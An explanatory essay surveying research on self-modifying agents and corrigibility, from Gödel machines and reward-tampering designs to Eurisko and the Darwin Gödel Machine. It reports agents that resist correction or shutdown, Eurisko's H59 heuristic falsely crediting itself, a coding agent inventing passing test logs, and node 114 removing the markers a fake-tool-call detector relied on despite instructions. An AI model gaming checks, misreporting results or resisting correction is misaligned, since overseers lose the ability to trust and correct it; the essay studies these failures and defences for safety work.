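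An earlier design meets both conditions by requiring a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts, a problem solver that interacts with the world and a searcher that looks for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which takes computing time into account. The searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine, each paired with a candidate proof. When it proves that running a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine runs that rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the searcher.

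A Gödel machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so before it switches, it must prove that switching now beats waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites it accepts globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. A Gödel machine that valued chess wins would reject the constant utility function, because if its axioms are true, it cannot prove that a program indifferent to winning will win more.

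Requiring proof rules out some good rewrites. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to ignore real improvements. A machine with limited time and memory must ignore more of them. The later Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of proving them. Requiring proof also doesn't protect anything the utility function leaves out. In Schmidhuber's typical version, utility is the expected sum of reward inputs. He notes that in some environments the way to maximise reward is to repeat one action that stimulates a pleasure centre, as fast as possible and forever. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, without violating its original utility function.

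Hibbard's proof that an agent would not rewrite its utility function, Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*, also assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard finds this reasonable because there is little point in self-modification without gain. Schmidhuber's standard machine has the same rule, though a variant accepts any rewrite that provably does no harm. Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks ties, so it covers every optimal realistic policy, whereas Hibbard shows only that a safe one exists. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement is true even of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees every edit as a tie, so the strict-improvement rule stops it from editing even though it doesn't know which edits are dangerous.

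### An agent that resists repair

Theorem 16 is reassuring only if the original utility function is right. Everitt and colleagues name three situations in which a realistic agent causes problems by keeping its original goal.

Suppose the designers realise that they wanted a practice partner for beginners, and to correct their mistake they prepare an update that would make the chess program win only 20% of its games. The program's present utility function values the update at 2 and carrying on at 6, so the program has a reason to prevent the update, by the same calculation that makes it reject the bug. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it has no incentive to resist such corrections.

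The designers may also have intended the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want. If they build this badly, a realistic agent will expect its later self to pursue something it does not value now, and will modify itself to stop learning. Exploration can fail for a similar reason. An agent with mistaken beliefs about the world may need to try actions that look bad, and designers can force it to act at random some of the time. But random actions lower expected utility according to the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove the rule that requires them.

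In Everitt and colleagues' model, only the agent can modify itself. They set aside the case in which someone else changes it back, so they do not prove that the agent will fight its designers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this paper and the later one on reward tampering to argue more broadly that an agent has a formally derived incentive to modify the human process that enforces its goal whenever that process stands in its way. This is a fair reading for agents that anticipate the effects of being corrected, but an ignorant agent has no such incentive because it does not expect a correction to change what it will do.

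An agent can also lose the ability to learn without wanting to protect its goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses a finding by Wang and colleagues that edits which improve performance can undermine later learning. If an agent keeps enlarging the range of patterns it can represent, it may do better at its present task. Its designers can still correct individual mistakes, but a limited number of corrections will no longer determine how it should act in new cases.

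### When the agent is only nearly optimal

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that always chooses the best action, and no real agent does. One might hope that a nearly perfect agent would be nearly safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this can fail badly. They study ε-optimisers, which are agents whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available choice. Such an agent may hand over to a successor whose behaviour at time t costs as much as

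min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

measured from time t onward. The second term is everything there is to lose.

The permitted loss grows over time because of discounting. A loss of δ at time t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ from the first step, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start can lose much more later. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum value of 10, the permitted loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23, and the full 10 from step 45.

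Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. It has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and each policy in a long series selects the next as its successor. With these numbers, the policies choose the good action through step 44 and the bad action forever after. At the start, this plan is worth about 0.097 less than perfect behaviour, which is within the agent's tolerance. An agent that had to stay within ε of the best choice at every step, without handing over to worse successors, could not deteriorate in this way.

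A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and the initial tolerance is still 1% of the maximum, the permitted loss reaches the maximum after about 460 steps. The result matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does, since the loss discounted from the start never exceeds ε. Tětek and colleagues think this will often be true of designers, who may introduce discounting only to make the computation manageable.

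Errors in what the agent knows are less dangerous in this model. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 out of 10. With an error of the same size in its beliefs about the next percept, it can lose about 1.65, but this loss does not grow with time either. The agent keeps choosing well by its slightly mistaken standards, and it has no reason to install a successor that is worse by those standards. These bounds require the error to be small for every possible history. They do not cover a utility function that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few situations, and an optimiser may seek out those situations.

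The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would suffer it. They suggest studying random errors instead of errors with a fixed upper limit, and ask whether an agent that could reason about its own mistakes would be more reluctant to modify itself.

Both papers assume that the agent knows what its edits do. Tětek and colleagues allow mistaken beliefs about the world, but in their model a chosen policy still takes over exactly as specified. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, because a real agent would have to learn what happens when it modifies itself. If a realistic agent does not know that a collision will damage its computer, it is no better protected than an ignorant one.

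### Reward functions that people keep correcting

Some agents have a reward function that designers train from human feedback and keep correcting. Such an agent may tamper with the feedback as well as the function. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward.

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study this with a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid that includes a user. The reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake, and the user corrects it if the agent visits the user's tile. The designers rely on the agent not walking around the user and not stepping on the tiles that switch the reward settings. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as influencing the reward function by causing such conditions to fail. Avoiding the user is therefore tampering,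 even though it leaves the reward function unchanged.

They compare five designs. The table gives the behaviour of an optimal agent of each kind in this grid.

| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | the reward it will receive | sets both rewards to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, foreseeing changes | its present reward function | avoids the user and the settings, and gathers rocks |
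| Current reward function, ignoring changes | its present reward function | does not avoid the user or touch the settings, and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | the reward function the user intends | visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | the reward function it would have had under a safe policy | gathers diamonds |

The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. As in the test from *Agent Incentives*, the agent can have a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through that thing to a reward. If the thing affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

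A standard agent's action can change the next reward function and, through it, the next reward. The second and third designs break this causal chain by scoring every future state with the present reward function. At time k, these agents maximise the sum of R(state at t; Θ at k) over future times t, where Θ is the reward function's settings, instead of the sum of R(state at t; Θ at t). This is current-utility evaluation applied to rewards.

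When people correct the reward function, such an agent may switch goals halfway through a job. It might push rocks into the goal area and then clear them out to make room for diamonds. An agent that foresees this will try to prevent the correction, which protects its mistaken preference for rocks. In its diagram, a longer chain runs from the present action to the next reward function, then to the next action and the resulting state, and finally to a reward that the present function assigns. This agent is the same as the "realistic agent" of 2016.

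The third design removes the longer chain by having the agent choose each action as if the present reward function will control all later actions. Its answers to the questions about utility and policy are the same as the ignorant agent's. The indifference that looked like a defect in 2016 now lets the user correct the agent without resistance, but the agent still will not protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether correction or protection matters more. Existing learning methods may already differ in this respect. Analyses cited in their paper suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, tend to take changes into account, while Q-learning, which learns from the action that looks best, tends to ignore them.

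These results depend on assumptions that can fail in practice. Like the predictive model, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next, or the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction. A reward function must also score states of the world, not the settings of later reward functions.

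### Learning a reward without steering it

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them. The last two designs in the table do plan for new information about their goal, but Everitt and colleagues set up the learning process so that the agent cannot gain by pushing the result in one direction.

A direct learner tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it never observes, and treats what the user says or does as evidence about that function. The intended function is a fact about the user that the agent cannot change, and the user's data affect the reward only through what the agent does after seeing them. By the second diagram rule, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. In the grid, it visits the user if it knows the user is trustworthy, and it would not learn from a source it considered unreliable.

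Like Dewey's value learner, this design depends heavily on what its designers tell it about possible goals and the evidence for them. The agent cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to the intended rewards, because it never sees those rewards. If the designers get this relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The agent can also behave badly to get information, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

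The counterfactual agent pursues the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Misleading the user now would not change what the user would have said under the safe policy. The designers no longer have to specify how feedback relates to the intended goal, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both forms of learning can also require a lot of computation.

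Everitt and colleagues suggest combining approaches, so that an agent learns its goal in one of these two ways but ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process itself. It would plan for new information but have no reason to stop its designers from replacing a learning process that had gone wrong.

### Paying the agent as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) takes a goal and constructs a version of it that accepts corrections. In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. An agent that wants only to reach the target will go straight there and refuse to shut down. If the designers penalise refusal, the agent detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, it may trigger requests on purpose.

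Hudson first gives the agent a free way to refuse any update, so that it has no reason to pay for another way of preventing one. The new goal then rewards each action according to what it would have been worth under the old goal if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

new reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts.

Q is the expected future reward under the old goal. The agent receives the new reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to preserve its goal.

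Suppose that under the old goal, going straight to the target is worth 9 if the agent refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, and pressing the button first is worth 8 either way. Under the transformed goal with δ = 0.1, going straight is worth 9.1 if the agent accepts and 9 if it refuses, and pressing the button first is worth 8.1 if it accepts and 8 if it refuses. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that the transformation yields a corrigible goal with no loss of performance before the first update request, provided that the original goal does not value its own preservation for its own sake and that the same action has the same effects on the world whichever goal motivates it. In Hudson's gridworld experiments, agents given standard training resisted correction, while agents with the transformed goal accepted it.

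The method requires designers to give the agent a working way to refuse updates, then rely on the bonus to keep the agent from using it. It also does not discourage the agent from blocking updates in a way that carries no penalty, so Hudson advises designers to attach at least a small penalty to any interference with the update channel. An agent with the basic version of the goal might still build other agents that resist correction, and Hudson gives a separate extension for that case.

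## Two programs that rewrote their own code: Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The agents in these formal models know exactly what each edit will do. Real programs that rewrite themselves usually have to make a change, run it and check whether a score goes up. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, both worked this way, and each produced an edit that raised a score by corrupting the records that the score was based on.

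### Heuristics that earn a rating

Eurisko followed a program called AM, which searched for new mathematical concepts using heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written. AM did well until its concepts became too complicated for those rules, and it had no way to find better ones. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program designed to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts.

Eurisko stores each concept as a "unit". In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the journalist George Johnson compares a unit to a box with slots for different kinds of information. For example, the unit for an energy gun in a war game has slots for the types of weapon it belongs to, its range, and who created the unit. Heuristics are also units, with slots that hold short pieces of code that test whether the rule applies and carry it out. Because heuristics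 work by examining and changing units, they can rewrite other heuristics.

Units also have a Worth, a number between 0 and 1000. The energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it. A separate slot, MyWorth, records how useful the unit itself has been to Eurisko. The energy gun's MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little. Other things being equal, Eurisko chooses heuristics with a higher Worth, so Worth is an internal signal that helps determine what the program does next.

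To rate heuristics by their results, Eurisko has to record which heuristic produced what, so each unit has a creator slot that holds a name. At first, every slot contained Lenat's name, but Johnson writes that more and more of them came to contain the name of a heuristic instead. A log of a March 1981 run, preserved among the files of Lenat (1981), lists a task to find examples of perfect squares, with a priority of 825 and credit given to heuristic H7.

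When these records were accurate, they could expose a bad rule. Eurisko once changed an AND to an OR in the test for whether H12, a successful heuristic, might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics against that kind of change, two of which became permanent in some form.

Eurisko was also good at finding loopholes. Lenat had it design fleets for a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and it won in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was happy with such designs because the goal was to win the tournament, not to learn about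 real warfare. But the program's own rating system was also a set of rules, and it might have loopholes too.

### The heuristic that took credit for everything

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it carefully, he realised that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to its list of discoverers.

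To see why this would work so well, suppose, with invented numbers, that ten other heuristics each make one valuable conjecture a day, and that every listed discoverer gains 10 points per conjecture. Each of the ten gains 10 points a day, while H59 gains 100 without discovering anything. If they all start at 500, H59 reaches the maximum of 1000 in five days, and the others take fifty.

In Lenat's account, H59 put false information into the records that Eurisko used to calculate ratings, without overwriting its own rating or changing the calculation. This is bypassing the check, like hanging a cloth over the cleaning robot's camera. Protecting the calculation alone would not have helped, because any heuristic could still have changed the list of discoverers.

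Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. If he had written a routine to remove false names from the list, for example, a heuristic that disabled it could have earned a high rating in the same way as H59. A second routine to guard the first would have had the same weakness. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify.

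Protecting code also prevents the program from improving it, but this was probably a small loss for Eurisko. Lenat had originally made its main control loop editable so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its attempts always caused bugs. Its edits elsewhere were only a little more successful. One general heuristic told it to replace an operation with a faster one whenever the faster one could often do the same job. Eurisko applied this to its own code by replacing EQUAL, which compares the contents of two structures, with the faster EQ, which tests whether they are the same object. A few of these changes were improvements, but most introduced bugs.

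During what Lenat calls an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko acquired a machine-made heuristic that it should eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. That heuristic happened to be one of the first Eurisko deleted, which Lenat attributes to luck. If Eurisko had processed the heuristics in a different order, it might have deleted many of its useful discoveries before reaching this one. Unlike H59, this heuristic did not benefit from the edits it recommended, so write access is dangerous even when no edit would raise a score.

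The evidence for both stories is Lenat's own account. He tells each in a single paragraph, without code or a log, and calls them bugs. He describes H59 as an example of a "generic type" of trick, which suggests that he saw more than one, but he gives no count. It is also hard to know how far the ratings were Eurisko's own, because Lenat went through the results of the fleet-design runs after every 12 hours or so of computing, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the tournament win and Eurisko with 40%.

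For decades, nobody but Lenat could check the story about H59. According to the programmer White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat kept the program's source code to himself and few people ever saw it run. The code was in a Stanford archive, behind a password that the archive removed only after Lenat's death. White_Flame found it there in November 2023, and another user has since run Eurisko with almost no changes. Somebody could now look for H59 in the code, or see whether a similar heuristic appears in a new run. Until then, the story is an anecdote, though a plausible one, because it requires only a score based on a list and a rule that can write to that list.

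### Testing rewrites instead of proving them

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that the proofs the original Gödel machine needs are impossible in practice for most changes, so they use tests instead. Their system improves a coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold. The system edits only the scaffold, which starts with just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

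Each round of the process has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

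Keeping the weaker agents lets the search return to ideas that become useful only later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

The choice of parent is what turns a high score into more descendants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give a formula for this step in a later version of the system, which uses a similar method:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + number of children),

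where m is the average of the three best scores in the archive. The chance of selecting an agent is proportional to its weight. If m is 0.45, a childless agent has a weight of 0.18 with a score of 0.3, and 0.62 with a score of 0.5. An agent that gained those 0.2 points by exploiting a flaw in the tests would therefore be about 3.4 times as likely to become a parent. The formula gives the same advantage to an agent that gained them honestly.

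Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported by users of open-source software. In a separate run, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The improved agents could view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

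The system had some room to game the benchmark, because when the model proposed a feature for SWE-bench, its prompt included the official tests for the task under review. The agent could not see these tests while solving tasks, however, and the prompt asked for general improvements. Most of the improvement seems real, since the gains carried over to tasks that the system had not used. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the original scaffold.

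### Test results that the agent made up

The agents sometimes received false information that they had produced themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that when the record of earlier tool use became very long, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to write out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one example, without running any tests, it made up a convincing report from the test suite of Django, a framework for building websites. The report listed six tests as passing in a total of 0.001 seconds. The model added that such a short time was to be expected and concluded that it had fixed the problem.

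The invented log then became part of the agent's context, the text the model reads before each step, so in later steps the agent treated its code as if it had passed the tests. This account comes from *The Darwin Gödel Machine* by Sakana AI, a company that helped develop the system.

Sakana AI presents this as an example of the system hacking its reward function, but that does not seem right for the ordinary benchmark runs. SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code, so an invented log cannot earn points. The agent's own tests are a separate internal signal that helps it decide whether to keep working. By inventing their results, the agent bypassed that check and was more likely to stop with faulty code. The effect resembles that of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that their reward-seeker gains from its false observations, while the invented results would tend to lower this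 agent's score. The simplest explanation is that the model was imitating the many real tool calls in its context.

### Removing the markers

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system could fix this fault by running it for 150 rounds with a new score for how well each agent avoided inventing tool calls.

Whenever an agent really used a tool, its scaffold added special markers to the record of the call. A model that imitated such a record would probably copy the markers too, so their detector searched the text that the model had written itself and flagged any markers as a sign of a faked tool call.

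Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and received a score between 0 and 2 for each. It earned the first point if the log contained no invented tool calls. It could then earn the second by using tools in every call to the model, so an agent could not get full marks by giving up tools. The final score was the average over the three tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough because an agent that invents tool calls in one task is likely to do so in others.

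Zhang and colleagues describe two of the resulting agents in detail. Node 96, named after its place in the archive, scored 1.67, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls, which made false calls easier to detect. The system then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's text if the tool had not run. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial but honest solution. It does not stop the model from inventing results, but it can keep them from misleading later steps. Deleting these calls would also remove evidence that the detector looks for, so the high score alone would not have shown that the solution was honest.

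Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. Its code no longer added the markers, although the instructions explicitly prohibited changing them. It recorded the same information about each tool call under ordinary labels, so the model had no marker to copy if it imitated one of these records. The detector therefore found nothing, although the agent had not solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the agent also earned the second point on every task.

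The agents could not see or edit the functions that calculated the score. Hiding them appears to have helped, since Zhang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible. But hiding the functions did not protect the markers, which the agent's own code produced. Like H59, node 114 bypassed a check by changing the check's input. A detector that got its record of tool use from outside the scaffold would have been harder to fool this way.

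### Comparing the two programs

The main differences concern how much each program could edit and how people discovered the problem.

| | Eurisko | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What it could edit | at first, all of its code, including the rating system | the agent's scaffold, including the code that added the markers |
| What it could not edit | later, a small protected layer | the language model, the scoring functions, the archive and the choice of parents |
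| What the edit changed | the list of discoverers | the record of tool calls |
| What rewarded the edit | the Worth rating | the score for avoiding invented tool calls |
| How people caught it | Lenat monitored a heuristic whose success he could not explain | researchers read the saved changes to the code |

Neither program had to want a higher score for this to happen. H59 was a short rule that could work without any understanding of what Worth was or why it mattered. Once it existed, it received a high rating, and Eurisko became more likely to use it. The rating explains why H59 did well but not how Eurisko came to write it, and Lenat does not say.

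The case for a motive is stronger with the Darwin Gödel Machine, because a language model wrote the edit and could read an instruction not to make it. Hacking was also more frequent when the scoring functions were visible, which suggests that the model sometimes used what it knew about the check. But this is weak evidence about node 114, because the functions were hidden in that run. A comment in node 114's new code describes the change as replacing text markers with a structured format, which is a common way to tidy up a program. The model may have been trying to defeat the detector, or it may have made an innocent change that broke it. Selection acted only after the model had written the edit, so it isn't evidence for either explanation.

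Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests an experiment in which researchers give the model the same code but guarantee it a perfect score whatever it does. If the model then stopped removing the markers, that would be evidence that it had removed them to raise its score. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

In both programs, people discovered the problem by looking at what the successful edit did. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes this easier because it saves every change and the agent it came from. Sakana AI says this record let the team quickly catch the removal of the markers. But the two edits were also easy to notice, since one heuristic had nearly the highest possible rating and one agent had a perfect score. A similar trick that gave a smaller advantage might have attracted less attention. The code also becomes harder to read as edits accumulate, and *Hyperagents*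 warns that such systems could change faster than people can audit them.

### What later versions keep fixed

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while working on a task. The survey mostly describes the field as one in which programs are gaining more control over their own design.

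In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the model looked for improvements by following a fixed prompt written for coding agents. *Hyperagents* describes a version that puts the procedure for making improvements in the same editable program as the agent that does the tasks, so the system can also change how it makes future changes, including its prompts, memory and tools.

The system still cannot edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the way it selects parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the archive and the selection of parents fixed in 2025 because their computing budget was limited. The 2026 paper's reasons for fixing these parts include preventing the gaming of evaluations, safety and keeping the runs comparable.

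The fixed evaluator works well for tasks whose answers somebody else has recorded. In one set of tasks, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it, and the evaluator compares the prediction with the real decision. The agent cannot improve its score by changing its own logs, but it might still learn peculiarities of the training examples. The system therefore chooses parents by their results on a second set of papers, and the researchers measure final performance on a third set that the agents never see. Accuracy on this third set rose from 0 to 71%, although the initial agent scored 0 because it gave answers in the wrong format. The researchers acknowledge that keeping the final tests separate does not rule out gaming during the search.

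The agents also began keeping records without being told to. They wrote programs to track their scores and a memory file explaining what had worked. One agent noticed that it was accepting 99% of papers with only 49% accuracy, and a correction raised its accuracy to 63%. Like Eurisko's lists of discoverers, these records are internal signals in editable code. A false entry would not change the official score, but it could mislead an agent making later edits, just as the invented test results misled the coding agent.

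A small experiment compared random selection of parents, a selection rule that the agents could edit, and the fixed rule that people had written. The average scores on two kinds of tasks were 0.428, 0.491 and 0.532 respectively. The agents improved on random selection by rediscovering standard methods for balancing promising candidates against less explored ones, but they did not beat the fixed rule. With five runs of each version, none of the differences was statistically significant. So far, there is no sign that keeping the selection rule fixed makes the system perform worse.

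The drawback of keeping the evaluator fixed is harder to measure. Progress in these experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the researchers suggest that the unchanging tasks and scores may be one reason. They propose letting future systems develop new tasks and evaluators as they improve. This might prolong progress, but it would also let the system edit the test used to select which of its changes are kept.

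## Agents that write the tests they must pass

Researchers supplied the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests and kept them fixed. For many tasks no tests exist, so a self-improving agent writes its own and uses them to decide which changes to keep. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model can revise a program and its tests at the same time.

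### Ten rounds of revision

Each run begins with a weak program for playing an Atari video game and a set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the language model reads the program, the tests, the test results and the record of earlier rounds, then submits new versions of the program and tests. The tests produce a self-score between 0 and 1, typically the share of tests the program passes. This self-score is an internal signal, and the model can edit the tests that produce it.

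The researchers measured real performance separately by running the final program for 30 complete games, six for each of five random seeds, and hiding the results from the model. These games also used conditions that the model could not observe. For example, the game might repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

Guo and colleagues tried seven models on five games. All 35 pairs of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final programs scored lower than random play. GPT-5.5's tests gave its programs a perfect self-score in every game:

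| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5's program | Self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

The count of 15 slightly overstates the problem, because six of those programs were Pong players with the lowest possible score, −21, and random play does only slightly better. A self-score also measures something different from a game score, so a program can pass 90% of a set of simple tests and still play badly. The models also couldn't test for conditions they didn't know about. Even so, a self-score near 1 was a poor indicator of how well a program played, and the models were using it to guide their next edits.

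A model can write tests that miss its program's faults without trying to cheat. It may happen to test easy situations, or its tests may share the program's mistakes. If the model has misunderstood how the ball bounces, for instance, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests, and the program will pass.

Some programs never played well, which Guo and colleagues call a failure to discover. Others showed a failure to retain, in which the model found a useful strategy and later removed it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a real score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 1.00 throughout. A better rule for accepting updates can prevent this kind of loss, but it can't supply a strategy that the model never finds.

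### Why stricter tests did not help

Guo and colleagues then compared several acceptance rules on Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. They ran each of six models three times under each rule. The averages below give each model equal weight.

| Rule | When it accepts an update | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | always | 9.1 |
| Stricter tests only | the new tests are no weaker than the old ones | 7.3 |
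| Baseline test | the program beats a trivial one | 6.1 |
| Self-test gate | the model's own tests support it; otherwise the old program and tests stay | 9.6 |
| Sealed audit | the program does not do clearly worse than the old one in hidden games | 21.5 |
| Leaked audit | as for the sealed audit, but the model sees the audit scores | 15.4 |

The self-test gate's average leaves out Kimi-K2.5, which ran out of time. The other five models averaged 9.8 with no protection, so the gate made almost no difference here.

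Four of the six models did worse when they could only make their tests stricter. The rule prevents a model from openly weakening a test, but it doesn't make the tests cover the right situations. If every test uses a slow ball, the model can raise the required success rate from 80% to 90% without learning anything about fast balls. The rule may also keep a bad test in place, because deleting it would count as weakening the suite.

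The baseline test has a different gap, because a program whose score falls from 17 to 7 can still beat a trivial opponent. Neither rule checks whether the new program is worse than the one it replaces, which is what matters for retaining a good strategy.

### The sealed audit

The audit is an external check that Guo and colleagues call SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The model continues to write and use its own tests, but they no longer decide which program survives. In each round, software outside the model's control does the following:

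1. It makes basic checks that the new program and tests are valid, and rejects them if they are not.
2. It runs the model's tests and logs the self-score for later analysis.
3. It runs the old and new programs on the same fixed set of hidden games, repeating each game, and averages the results. Call the old program's score b and the new one's c.
4. It calculates an allowance, δ = max(δ_min, ρ × |b|), where δ_min is a fixed minimum and ρ is a fraction of the old score.
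5. It accepts the update if c ≥ b − δ. Otherwise it keeps both the old program and the old tests.
6. It returns only "accept" or "reject" to the model, and hides the games, the scores and the allowance.

With invented settings of ρ = 0.1 and a small δ_min, an update can replace a program that scores 14 if it scores at least 12.6. The audit blocks sudden losses better than gradual ones, because it compares each update with the current program instead of the best so far. Five accepted losses of 10% in a row would lower the score from 14 to about 8.3.

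The audit improved the average result for all six models on Breakout. Gemini-3-Flash rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference of 30.5. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro rose from 19.1 to 35.1, although its three audited runs differed by up to 52 points. In twelve comparisons on three other games, the audit raised the final score in nine, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one. Both ties were Pong programs that stayed at −21 and had no good strategy for the audit to protect.

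Five of the six models did worse when shown the audit scores after a rejection, and none did better. The average fell from 21.5 to 15.4, though much of this drop came from Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which fell to 12.7. Without that model, whose results varied widely, the average fell from 18.8 to 15.9. A numerical score gives the model a new target to adapt to and much more information than a single word does.

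The audit can also accept a harmful update. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later updates, which had audit scores between 5.7 and 8.0. This prevented further losses but left the real score at 13.8.

### What rollback achieves by itself

SEAL uses outside evidence and restores the old version after a rejection, which is called rollback. The self-test gate also uses rollback but relies on the model's own tests, so comparing the two shows how much the outside evidence adds.

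It seemed to add a lot in the first Breakout experiment, but the rules of that experiment did not give every model the same number of attempts. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a pilot that gave each of four models the same number of proposed updates.

| Average over four models | No protection | Self-test gate | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Fall from the best score in the run | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
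| Rejected updates | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

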